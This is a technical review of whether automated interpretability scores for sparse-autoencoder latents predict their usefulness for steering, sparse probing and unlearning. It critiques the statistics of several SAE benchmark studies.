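Intruder detection may also allow a shortcut. The software highlights the tokens on which the latent fires, but in the intruder it highlights random tokens. If a latent fires on unrelated nouns, a judge might spot the intruder because its highlights fall on commas and articles. Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language-model judge with a small text-embedding model that checks whether activating texts resemble one another. This method is much faster, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, probably because the small model gives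 too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

Intruder detection leaves out the description but still favours simple latents. If "small" is highlighted in four of the five texts, the intruder is easy to spot, so a dictionary of single-word latents would score very well. Paulo and Belrose tested only TopK SAEs, and their results do not show whether intruder detection would rank SAE designs differently from the automated interpretability score.

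## How far the score predicts steering

A researcher can steer a language model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text. The automated score doesn't take the decoder into account, so an SAE with a high score may not steer well. The score could still predict steering indirectly if the training that makes latents easy to describe also gives them effective directions. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a weak positive link between score and steering across 90 SAEs. The link was weaker and less certain among equally sparse SAEs.

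### How AxBench scores steering

Wang and colleagues steer with the formula

$$x^{\mathrm{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

where $x$ is the activation at some layer, $v_f$ is the decoder direction of latent $f$, and $m_f$ sets the scale, for example the latent's highest activation. The steering factor $\alpha$ is the researcher's choice. If it is too small the text does not change, and if it is too large the text falls apart.

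They measured the result with AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced to compare ways of controlling a model. A judge model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the user's instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

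or zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some examples. They asked a model for YouTube channel names while steering it with a "dinosaur" latent, and it suggested names such as "Dino Academy". The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which makes 1.5. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 because it ignored the question.

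The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three ratings are 1. An average of 0.15 therefore means that at most 15% of the responses were rated above zero on all three questions.

For each concept, AxBench takes ten instructions from a public collection and tries 14 steering factors. It picks the factor that scores best on five of the instructions and reports its score on the other five.

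### Ninety SAEs scored both ways

Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The 30 combine five architectures with six levels of sparsity, from an L0 of about 50 to about 820. All have about 16,000 latents and read from a layer near the middle of the model. For each SAE, the team averaged the automated scores of 100 random latents, then steered with the same latents, trying six steering factors for each.

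They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between the automated score and steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). In about 65% of pairs without ties, the SAE with the higher automated score also steered better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

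| SAEs compared | Number | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 66% | 0.071 |
| Gated | 18 | -0.20 | 40% | 0.258 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.016 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 68% | 0.039 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 69% | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 61% | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 73% | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 65% | 0.017 |
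| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.074 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.382 |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.367 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | -0.22 | 39% | 0.284 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | -0.05 | 48% | 0.848 |

Interpretability and steering scores are positively correlated on all three models and for every architecture except Gated, but the groups are small. The "95% CI" that Wang and colleagues give for each group is easy to misread because it is centred on zero. It shows the range in which tau would usually fall by chance if the two scores were unrelated, which for 15 SAEs is about 0.37 in either direction. With 14 groups, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.0036, and only Qwen and the sparsest group meet that threshold.

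### The comparison a designer makes

Researchers usually compare a new SAE design with older ones at the same L0, as SAEBench recommends. The relevant figure is therefore the average tau within the six sparsity groups, which is only 0.165, meaning that 58% of pairs are in the same order. Its 95% interval runs from -0.029 to 0.359, so the data are compatible with anything from no link to one as strong as the overall link.

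The link is probably weaker at equal sparsity, because a low L0 makes the automated test easier. In Wang and colleagues' account of SAEBench's procedure, a random text counts as activating if the latent fires in it at more than 1% of its highest activation. If we ignore that threshold, the earlier calculation for 21-token texts implies that a judge that recognises only strong activations would score about 0.96 at an L0 of 50 and 0.53 at 820, though the true gap is probably smaller. If sparse SAEs also steer better, the interpretability and steering scores will agree across sparsity levels, even if neither helps a designer choose between architectures.

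The sparsity groups don't quite match the situation of a designer either, who needs to compare SAEs for the same model. Each group contains five architectures on each of three models, so only 30 of its 105 pairs are comparisons of this kind. The rest are across models, such as a TopK SAE for Gemma against a Gated SAE for Qwen. Wang and colleagues do not report tau with both the model and the sparsity held fixed, which would leave five SAEs in each group.

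Few people use SAEs with an L0 of 520 or 820, and the average tau is 0.36 in the three sparsest groups, which cover most of the usual range. This is a fair defense of the score, but the average depends heavily on the group at an L0 of 50, and the result at 160 is already weak.

If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, a tau of 0.165 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.26. A designer who picked the candidate with the highest automated score would then get, on average, about a quarter of the improvement in steering score that they would get by picking on the steering score itself. At the overall tau of 0.298, they would get about 45% of it.

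### What the two scores share

The automated score and the steering score are not independent, because both depend on the description that the automated pipeline wrote for each latent. AxBench's judge checks the steered response for the concept in that description. A wrong description therefore lowers both scores, since it does not predict where the latent fires and it makes the judge look for the wrong concept. An SAE whose latents happen to be easy for the explainer to describe could do well on both without having better decoder directions. Both scores also use the same 100 latents, so a lucky sample of easily described latents can raise both.

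Some descriptions probably have the opposite effect. One example from Wang and colleagues is "pronouns and verbs indicating relationships or contributions in various contexts". Almost any fluent answer contains pronouns and verbs, so a lenient judge could find the concept in text that steering had barely changed. But a judge would do badly at predicting activations from the same vague description.

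Noise also weakens the link. The average steering score before any selection of latents was between 0.133 and 0.171, depending on the model, so most of the 500 responses per SAE scored zero. If 12% of responses average 1.25 and the rest score zero, the SAE's score is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.018, or more if responses for the same latent are similar. The automated score is also noisier than usual, because averaging over 100 latents instead of 1,000 roughly triples its standard error. This noise moves tau towards zero, while shared descriptions probably raise it. A study could separate these effects by having people, or a different pipeline, describe the concepts to steer towards.

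### Whether the link vanishes among the best latents

Wang and colleagues make a second and more striking claim, that the link disappears among the latents that steer best. To find those latents, they amplify one latent at a time after a neutral opening ("From my experience,") and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. In their experiments this is the change in

$$C = -\log p_{\mathrm{top}}$$

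where $p_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $C$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of -1.39. They favour latents with a large change in either direction.

Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gain is luck, because for each SAE the team tried several sets of latents, some very small, ran the steering test on each and kept the best. They also claim an average improvement of 52.52% over the strongest earlier selection method, but the averages in their results imply about 30%.

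The evidence for the vanishing link is a tau of -0.069 (95% interval -0.202 to 0.067). However, this does not relate the automated score to steering after selection. It relates the automated score to each SAE's percentage gain,

$$L = \frac{g_{\mathrm{after}} - g_{\mathrm{before}}}{g_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

where $g$ is the steering score. That is a different question, as an invented example shows. One SAE has an automated score of 0.80, and selection raises its steering score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 200%. Another has an automated score of 0.85 and goes from 0.20 to 0.50, a gain of 150%. The second SAE is easier to describe and steers better both before and after selection, yet its percentage gain is smaller. Anyone looking only at gains would conclude that interpretability hurts.

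The near-zero result may even mean that the original link survived. Writing $\mu$ for the automated score and taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \log(1+L)) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \log g_{\mathrm{after}}) - \mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \log g_{\mathrm{before}})$$

If the left side is close to zero, the two terms on the right are about equal, so the automated score covaries with steering about as much after selection as before. This is only a rough guide, because Kendall's tau uses ranks rather than covariances, but it is enough to show that the reported figure does not support the claim.

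The analysis also compares whole SAEs, although the claim is about individual latents. Each SAE's automated score is still the average over all 100 latents, including those the selection threw out. The direct test would correlate each latent's automated score with its steering score. Wang and colleagues had both scores for thousands of latents but do not report this correlation.

### Why a latent can detect a concept without producing it

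Other researchers have studied individual latents, with results less favourable to the score. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes in a way people can understand.

To tell them apart, they start from the tokens that a latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. Multiplying the direction by the model's output matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep the top 20. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent after "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of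 size $|V|$, they compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it does not make the model write "primary". Strong steering makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word were "primary". The latent represents a word the model has just read, and later layers use it to predict what comes next. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produces "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

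Few of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on both measures. Latents in the first half of the model tend to have high input scores and almost no effect on the output, and the pattern reverses in the last third. Both scores are low in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues took their SAEs from the middle layers, so the link they found could differ in layers where one kind of latent dominates.

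The input score compares the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens its decoder promotes. It differs from the automated score because a latent can be easy to describe even if the two sets of tokens do not match. The distinction between activating and promoted tokens helps explain why the automated score might miss latents that are useful for steering. For example, a latent that helps the model write "hair" may fire on many different words that come before it, and an explainer given only those texts may find no pattern.

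Paulo and colleagues found such a latent in Gemma-2-9B. Amplifying it makes the model write words to do with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6, on a test where guessing gets 0.5. To measure this kind of interpretability, they proposed intervention scoring. An explainer describes the effect of amplifying a latent, and a judge model estimates how likely that description is, given text written with and without the intervention. With $z$ for the description, $i$ for steered text and $g$ for ordinary text, the score is

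$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

Steering any latent strongly enough can make its effect obvious, because the model ends up repeating one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at equal strength, which they measure by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Scores for latents from a trained SAE differed clearly from scores for latents from a randomly initialised one, so the scoring passes a basic control.

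Across latents in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Latents that were harder to describe from their activating texts tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

This is compatible with the positive link Wang and colleagues found. Within one SAE, the latents that are easiest to describe may be slightly worse for steering, even if SAEs with higher average scores steer slightly better. Layer 32 of 42 is also late in the model, where Arad and colleagues found the most output features. Paulo and colleagues used separate descriptions for the two scores, so one bad description could not lower both. A high average score is weak evidence that an SAE is good for steering, and there is no good reason to pick its highest-scoring latents to steer with.

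### What better detection does for steering

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, provides another test because it measures both how well each method detects a concept and how well it steers. Its concepts come from Neuronpedia's automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The table shows scores for some of the methods, averaged over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

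| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: a direction trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
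| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe: a classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the two SAE rows, which are the most relevant, choosing latents with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers worse than either SAE method. If detection and steering are this loosely connected, we can't expect a score for how predictably a latent fires to tell us much about the effect of amplifying it. ReFT-r1 does well on both detection and steering, but its training objective includes steering.

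In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also partly blame the SAEs' poor results on automated descriptions. They write that Neuronpedia's pipeline tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. An SAE could therefore look bad at steering because the benchmark tested its latents on the wrong concepts.

Arad and colleagues tested whether selecting latents by output score improves steering. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, improvements of 86% and 21%. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues had published, 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already higher than those when they reran the benchmark, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Steering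 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### The 2026 reassessment

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automated descriptions with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and each tag, they checked whether the latent fires often in posts with the tag and rarely in posts without it. They dropped tags with too few posts, removed latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

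With these latents and labels, SAEs on Gemma-2-9B reached steering scores close to the published LoRA result on several forums. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench. The full title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" holds for the weaker baselines, but prompting remained better. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

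The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a good latent, while the LoRA result comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new topics, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is simpler than a typical automated description, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that simpler labels can't explain the SAEs' whole improvement, because their concept ratings nearly caught up with those for prompting. The method also generalised to a layer and four forums that they had not used for tuning.

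When they left out the output score, steering got only slightly worse, even though the remaining steps depend only on when a latent fires. This is their most relevant result for the automated score. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the better labels were not the only reason they steered better.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is the best evidence that some measure of when latents fire can predict steering. It seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection did not help, probably because AxBench fixed the concept and used the best available latent, however poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any topic without a good match. Their measure is also more demanding than the automated score in some ways. It uses topics that people chose and counts the posts on a topic that the latent misses, while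 SAEBench's activating texts all come from places where the latent fires. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute automated scores for their latents, so their result doesn't show that the automated score would have picked the same ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen also report that SAEs with a very low L0 steered about as well as denser ones, and they contrast this with Wang and colleagues' finding. The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that the automated score predicts steering best among sparse SAEs, which does not mean that sparse SAEs steer best.

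The steering score can also be wrong. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for concept. In another, a "training" latent made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), which also got 0. Errors like these make steering look worse than it is and add noise to any correlation with the automated score.

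### Measuring steering directly

The automated score remains tempting because it is much faster to compute. Wang and colleagues needed 8 to 12 minutes per SAE for the automated score and 15 to 23 hours for the steering score, plus about five dollars in judge fees. Running the steering test on all 90 SAEs was a large project, but most teams that can train SAEs could realistically run it on a shortlist of four or five.

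The output score takes much less compute, at one short run of the model per latent, and it measures an effect on the output, but it is not a complete substitute either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) covers several ways of ranking latents for steering and reports that none of them kept improving steering as more top-ranked latents were added. Some highly ranked latents had little effect or a harmful one. Predicting side effects is harder still. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), no earlier work offered a way to tell, without steering, which latents would work stably across contexts and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

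## How far the score predicts probing and unlearning

Unlike steering, probing uses only the latents' activations. The automated interpretability score does too, so a link between the two should be easier to find. Shuffling the decoder directions left the automated score unchanged in Chanin's test, and it also left five-latent probing accuracy at 0.86. Unlearning needs both the encoder and the decoder.

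Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench paper does not report a correlation between the automated score and either probing or unlearning. There also seems to be no equivalent for these tasks of Wang and colleagues' steering study, which scored 90 SAEs on both interpretability and steering. The evidence is therefore less direct, and comes from how the tests work, how they rank the same SAEs, and a change to SAE training that affected some description scores much more than probing.

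### How sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a labelled concept from a model's internal activations. Sparse probing gives the classifier only a few latents to work with. If it still does well, the SAE has concentrated the concept in those latents. SAEBench's original version works as follows:

1. The benchmark takes 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They cover professions in short biographies, the category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of a file and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens.
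2. The software runs each text through the language model and the SAE, then averages every latent's activation over the text.
3. It compares these averages between texts with the concept and texts without it, and keeps the $k$ latents that differ most.
4. It fits a logistic regression to those latents and measures its accuracy on the test texts.

With $\bar h_j$ for the average activation of latent $j$, the classifier's estimate that a text has the concept is

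$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \bar h_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$. SAEBench uses a $k$ of 1, 2 or 5. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on 1, because a concept that sits in a single latent is the easiest for a person to find.

The larger version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It also penalizes large weights in the classifier and sets the strength of that penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and checks which strength predicts that part best. The result therefore depends less on one arbitrary training setting.

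### Why a describable latent may be a poor probe

The automated score averages over a random sample of latents, while a one-latent probe uses the best latent in the dictionary for each task. The 35 tasks can use at most 35 latents, or about 0.2% of an SAE with 16,384. If all 35 improved from the automated test's floor of 0.714 to a perfect score, the average over the whole dictionary would rise by only 0.0006, far below the smallest reliable difference of about 0.016. Any link between the score and probing results must therefore come from something that affects the whole dictionary, such as how well the SAE was trained.

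They also penalise different errors. Consider two invented latents for French text:

- The first fires on 60% of French texts and on nothing else. As with the "mammal" latent that does not fire on pigs, a judge with the description "French text" would still get nearly everything right. A probe misses the other 40% of French texts and, with equal numbers of French and other texts, reaches an accuracy of 0.80.
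- The second fires strongly on all French texts and weakly on many others. A judge with the same description loses a point for each random text with a weak activation. The probe can set its threshold above the weak activations and classify every text correctly.

The second latent is the better probe but gets the lower automated score. Chanin's tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, suggest that this happens to real SAEs too. Chanin measured how closely the decoder directions matched the true features, and also whether latents fired at the right times, which penalises firing when the feature is absent. With one latent per task, probing accuracy for single features had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the first measure but only 0.31 with the second. With 16 latents, the correlations were 0.49 and -0.22. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can learn its own threshold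 for each latent, so it does not penalise one that fires too often.

### How reliable sparse probing is

A weak link between the automated score and probing would be hard to interpret if probing scores were mostly noise, but Chanin judges sae-probes, the larger version of the probing test, to be the most reliable metric in the audit. Its scores varied 5.4 to 6.6 times as much across four clearly different SAEs as they did between points in training. The ratio was 4.2 for the original one-latent version and 1.8 for the automated score. The larger version is also more repeatable on a fixed SAE, with a smallest reliable difference of 0.004 for one latent, against 0.035 for the original.

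Both versions are worse at distinguishing similar SAEs. Among Chanin's four Matryoshka variants, the choice of variant accounted for 27% of the variance in one-latent sae-probes scores, above the 20% that Chanin requires for reliable evidence. In the original version it accounted for 5%, while the training seed accounted for 71%, and a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds. Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range and do little to separate architectures, widths or levels of sparsity.

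The artificial data gives some evidence that probing measures SAE quality. Accuracy rose with the number of correctly learned directions when the tasks concerned features the SAE had room to learn, and the correlation was close to zero (0.01) for single features it had no room to learn. But probing accuracy can come close to its maximum before an SAE has learned the features well. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their decoder directions matched the true ones only moderately well (0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Chanin tested a simple sparse probe, so the results support the general method more than the 113-dataset version.

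### How the two tests order the same SAEs

Chanin's repeated runs on four public SAEs covered probing as well as the automated score. The table gives the averages.

| SAE | Automated score | Original probing, one latent | Original probing, five latents | sae-probes, one latent | sae-probes, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.724 |
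| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |

The last column is in exactly the reverse order of the automated score. Most of that reversal probably comes from differences between the language models. GPT-2 small is an old and weak model, so its activations may contain less information about the concepts, however good the SAE is. A study that pooled SAEs from several models could find a negative correlation for this reason alone.

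The two Gemma SAEs allow a fairer comparison because they read from the same layer of the same model. The wider SAE leads by 0.019 on the automated score, but on the original probing evaluation it trails by 0.034 with one latent and by 0.019 with five. On sae-probes, the two are tied with one latent, and the wider SAE trails by 0.006 with five. With five runs per SAE, evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Still, this is a single pair, and the two SAEs may differ in sparsity as well as width.

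SAEBench covers many more SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues describe its trends in words and plots, which are weaker evidence than a correlation. The automated score rises with width and often with lower L0. Probing changes little with width and tends to work best at a moderate L0. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka does best on probing at an L0 between 40 and 200, although its automated score is about the same as BatchTopK's. The best one-latent probing results come from ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, at an L0 above 200, where automated scores tend to be low. This result fits the invented French example, since latents in denser SAEs fire on more of the cases they should cover and also on more that they should not.

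The automated score and sparse probing differ more sharply in a small control experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. The automated score was only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs did far better on sparse probing. The random model's SAEs did about as well as single entries of the raw activation, or worse. Part of this gap comes from the networks themselves, because a probe on the full activation is right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Even so, an SAE's latents can be nearly as easy to describe as a normal SAE's and still isolate concepts poorly.

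In Chanin's longest training runs, the automated score and the scores on both kinds of probing rose together. A correlation across points in training would therefore be positive, but it would only show that trained SAEs do better than barely trained ones. It would not help someone choose between finished designs.

A better correlation would be easy to compute, because Karvonen and colleagues have published results for individual SAEs. Their Gemma-2-2B suite has seven designs at each of 18 combinations of width and target L0. Someone could calculate Kendall's tau between the automated score and probing within each combination, then average the results. If the two were unrelated and the combinations independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to distinguish a tau of 0.3 from zero. The true error would be larger, because the same seven designs appear in every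 combination.

### Agreement among all the metrics

Chanin measured how well SAEBench's metrics agree in general by correlating their rankings of SAEs. The average Spearman correlation between two metrics was 0.44 for four clearly different SAEs and 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka variants. Chanin concludes that the suite ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

We can infer little from these averages about how the automated score correlates with probing. The first average covers 30 metrics and the second 17, and many of these metrics are versions of one test with different numbers of latents. Each correlation is also computed from only four SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of four items has a standard deviation of 0.58, so a value of 0.5 for a particular pair of metrics would not be unusual even if they were unrelated.

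The near-zero agreement among similar SAEs does not show that the metrics measure different things either. On original one-latent probing, the rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of -0.33 between training seeds, so there was no stable order for the automated score to predict. One-latent sae-probes gave more consistent rankings, with an average correlation of 0.67 between seeds, the same as the automated score. These two metrics would be worth comparing on many more SAEs.

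### A training change that moved one score

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) comes close to an experiment on whether description scores predict probing performance. Delisle and Tan made one change to SAE training and measured both on eight language models.

Delisle and Tan start from the observation that in many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take on enormous values at certain tokens, which the model uses to direct attention. In the middle layers, a single direction, the first principal component, can then account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. A TopK SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so with many different combinations of latents. In the models Delisle and Tan examined, the combination contained between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones. Another training run usually produced a different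 set.

These latents matter a great deal to the reconstruction, so removing one can do disproportionate damage. In the most affected models they fill the top of any list that ranks latents by how much the language model's loss rises without them. To prevent this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training. With $v_1$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, and $x$ for the activation minus its average, the SAE learns to reconstruct

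$$x_\perp = x - (v_1^\top x)\,v_1$$

The removed part goes back in before the language model continues. They call this a bypass.

They used detection to score descriptions of each SAE's 100 most important latents and of 100 random ones. Scores are AUROC values, so guessing gives 0.5. For probing, they trained classifiers on 20 latents for four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotion, then averaged the accuracy over the tasks and five SAEs per condition. The table shows description scores with Qwen2.5-32B as the explainer and Mistral-Small-24B as the judge.

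| Model | Important latents, before and after | Random latents, before and after | Change in probing accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470, 0.727 | 0.753, 0.757 | -0.31 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566, 0.737 | 0.723, 0.737 | +0.50 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551, 0.732 | 0.773, 0.755 | +0.95 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568, 0.757 | 0.812, 0.799 | +0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521, 0.722 | 0.789, 0.818 | +0.38 |
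| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835, 0.742 | 0.819, 0.805 | -0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800, 0.760 | 0.832, 0.806 | +0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761, 0.768 | 0.833, 0.801 | +0.26 |

Across the eight models, the change in the important latents' score has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.1 with the change in probing accuracy. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. On Pythia-1.4B, the important latents' score rose from near chance to 0.732, while probing accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. GPT-2 had the largest rise in the score and the largest fall in probing accuracy.

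The size of the rise depends on which model writes the descriptions and which judges them. With the two roles swapped, the Pythia-1.4B score rose from 0.669 to 0.743. The scores of important latents fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in both arrangements, though the fall for Gemma with the roles swapped could be noise. Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely on the first token of a text, and the latents that reconstruct them fire almost entirely there too. "Fires at the start of a text" is an easy description to write and to check, which may be why those latents scored so well before the change.

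SAEBench scores random latents, and the bypass hardly changed their scores, which fell slightly on five of the eight models. The results therefore don't show that someone can raise an SAE's benchmark score this way without improving its probing. On Pythia-1.4B the SAE has 8,192 latents, so a gain of 0.181 on 100 of them raises the average by about 0.002. The repaired group was too small to have much effect on an average over the dictionary. A probe that uses the 20 most informative latents was unlikely to include that group, so the repair was unlikely to affect its results either.

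In Pythia-1.4B, the repair raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run from 8% to 92%. Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the important latents. After the repair, the success rate rose from 0 to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B. On Gemma-2-2B, it stayed at 64 to 65% even though the description score had fallen. The average doesn't show how easily the important latents can be described, so this may be worth reporting separately.

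Probing accuracy can also change. With one latent instead of 20, the bypass changed average accuracy by between -2.6 and +1.8 percentage points. Delisle and Tan also cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction varies equally, improves sparse probing but worsens reconstruction.

Their tests also include a harder version of the description score, in which the judge sees texts that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction instead of random inactive texts. For the random latents of the ordinary Pythia-1.4B SAE, this lowers the score from 0.773 to 0.668, removing more than a third of the margin over guessing, as one would expect if tests with random texts fail to detect descriptions that are too broad.

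### Whether SAE probes are useful at all

Even if the automated score predicted sparse probing, the practical value of that would depend on whether SAEs are worth using for probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes on SAE latents with logistic regression on the raw activations. According to Chanin, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when training data was scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts, although one might expect a small set of meaningful latents to help in these conditions. Chanin also cites a 2025 Google DeepMind report that found a similar result on a safety-related probing task.

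Delisle and Tan later found the same on ordinary data. On Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the full activation was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a probe on 20 latents of the standard SAE and 82.6% for one on 100. The gaps were wider on Gemma-2-9B, where the full activation gave 86.4%, 20 latents 79.8% and 100 latents 83.9%. The full-activation probe has the advantage of many more inputs (3,584 on Gemma-2-9B), but someone who only needs an accurate classifier has no reason to prefer the smaller set.

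This is stronger evidence against using SAEs as classifiers than against using sparse probing as a benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as a diagnostic, and they kept several tests on which simpler methods beat SAEs. Chanin cites the negative results but still recommends sae-probes for comparing SAEs. As a diagnostic, sparse probing tests whether a dictionary keeps a concept in one place, which matters even if a different tool classifies better.

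An ordinary probe also needs labelled examples, so it cannot find a concept that nobody has thought to label. To find such concepts, a researcher reads descriptions of latents, and poor descriptions waste time. The automated score is more relevant to this kind of search than to any probing benchmark, though a benchmark of labelled concepts can't test the search.

### How SAEBench measures unlearning

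Unlearning means removing a body of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tests whether latents can be used for this in two small chat models from Google's Gemma family, with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. Suppressing individual, interpretable biology latents made the models fail some of the questions, with little effect outside biology.

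Setting the latents to zero did not work, however. Farrell and colleagues had to force them to negative values, which pushes the activation away from the latent's direction instead of just removing its contribution. Accuracy may therefore fall because the intervention disrupts the model whenever biology comes up, even if the knowledge is still there. Suppressing several latents at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the interventions would have to improve before the approach could compete.

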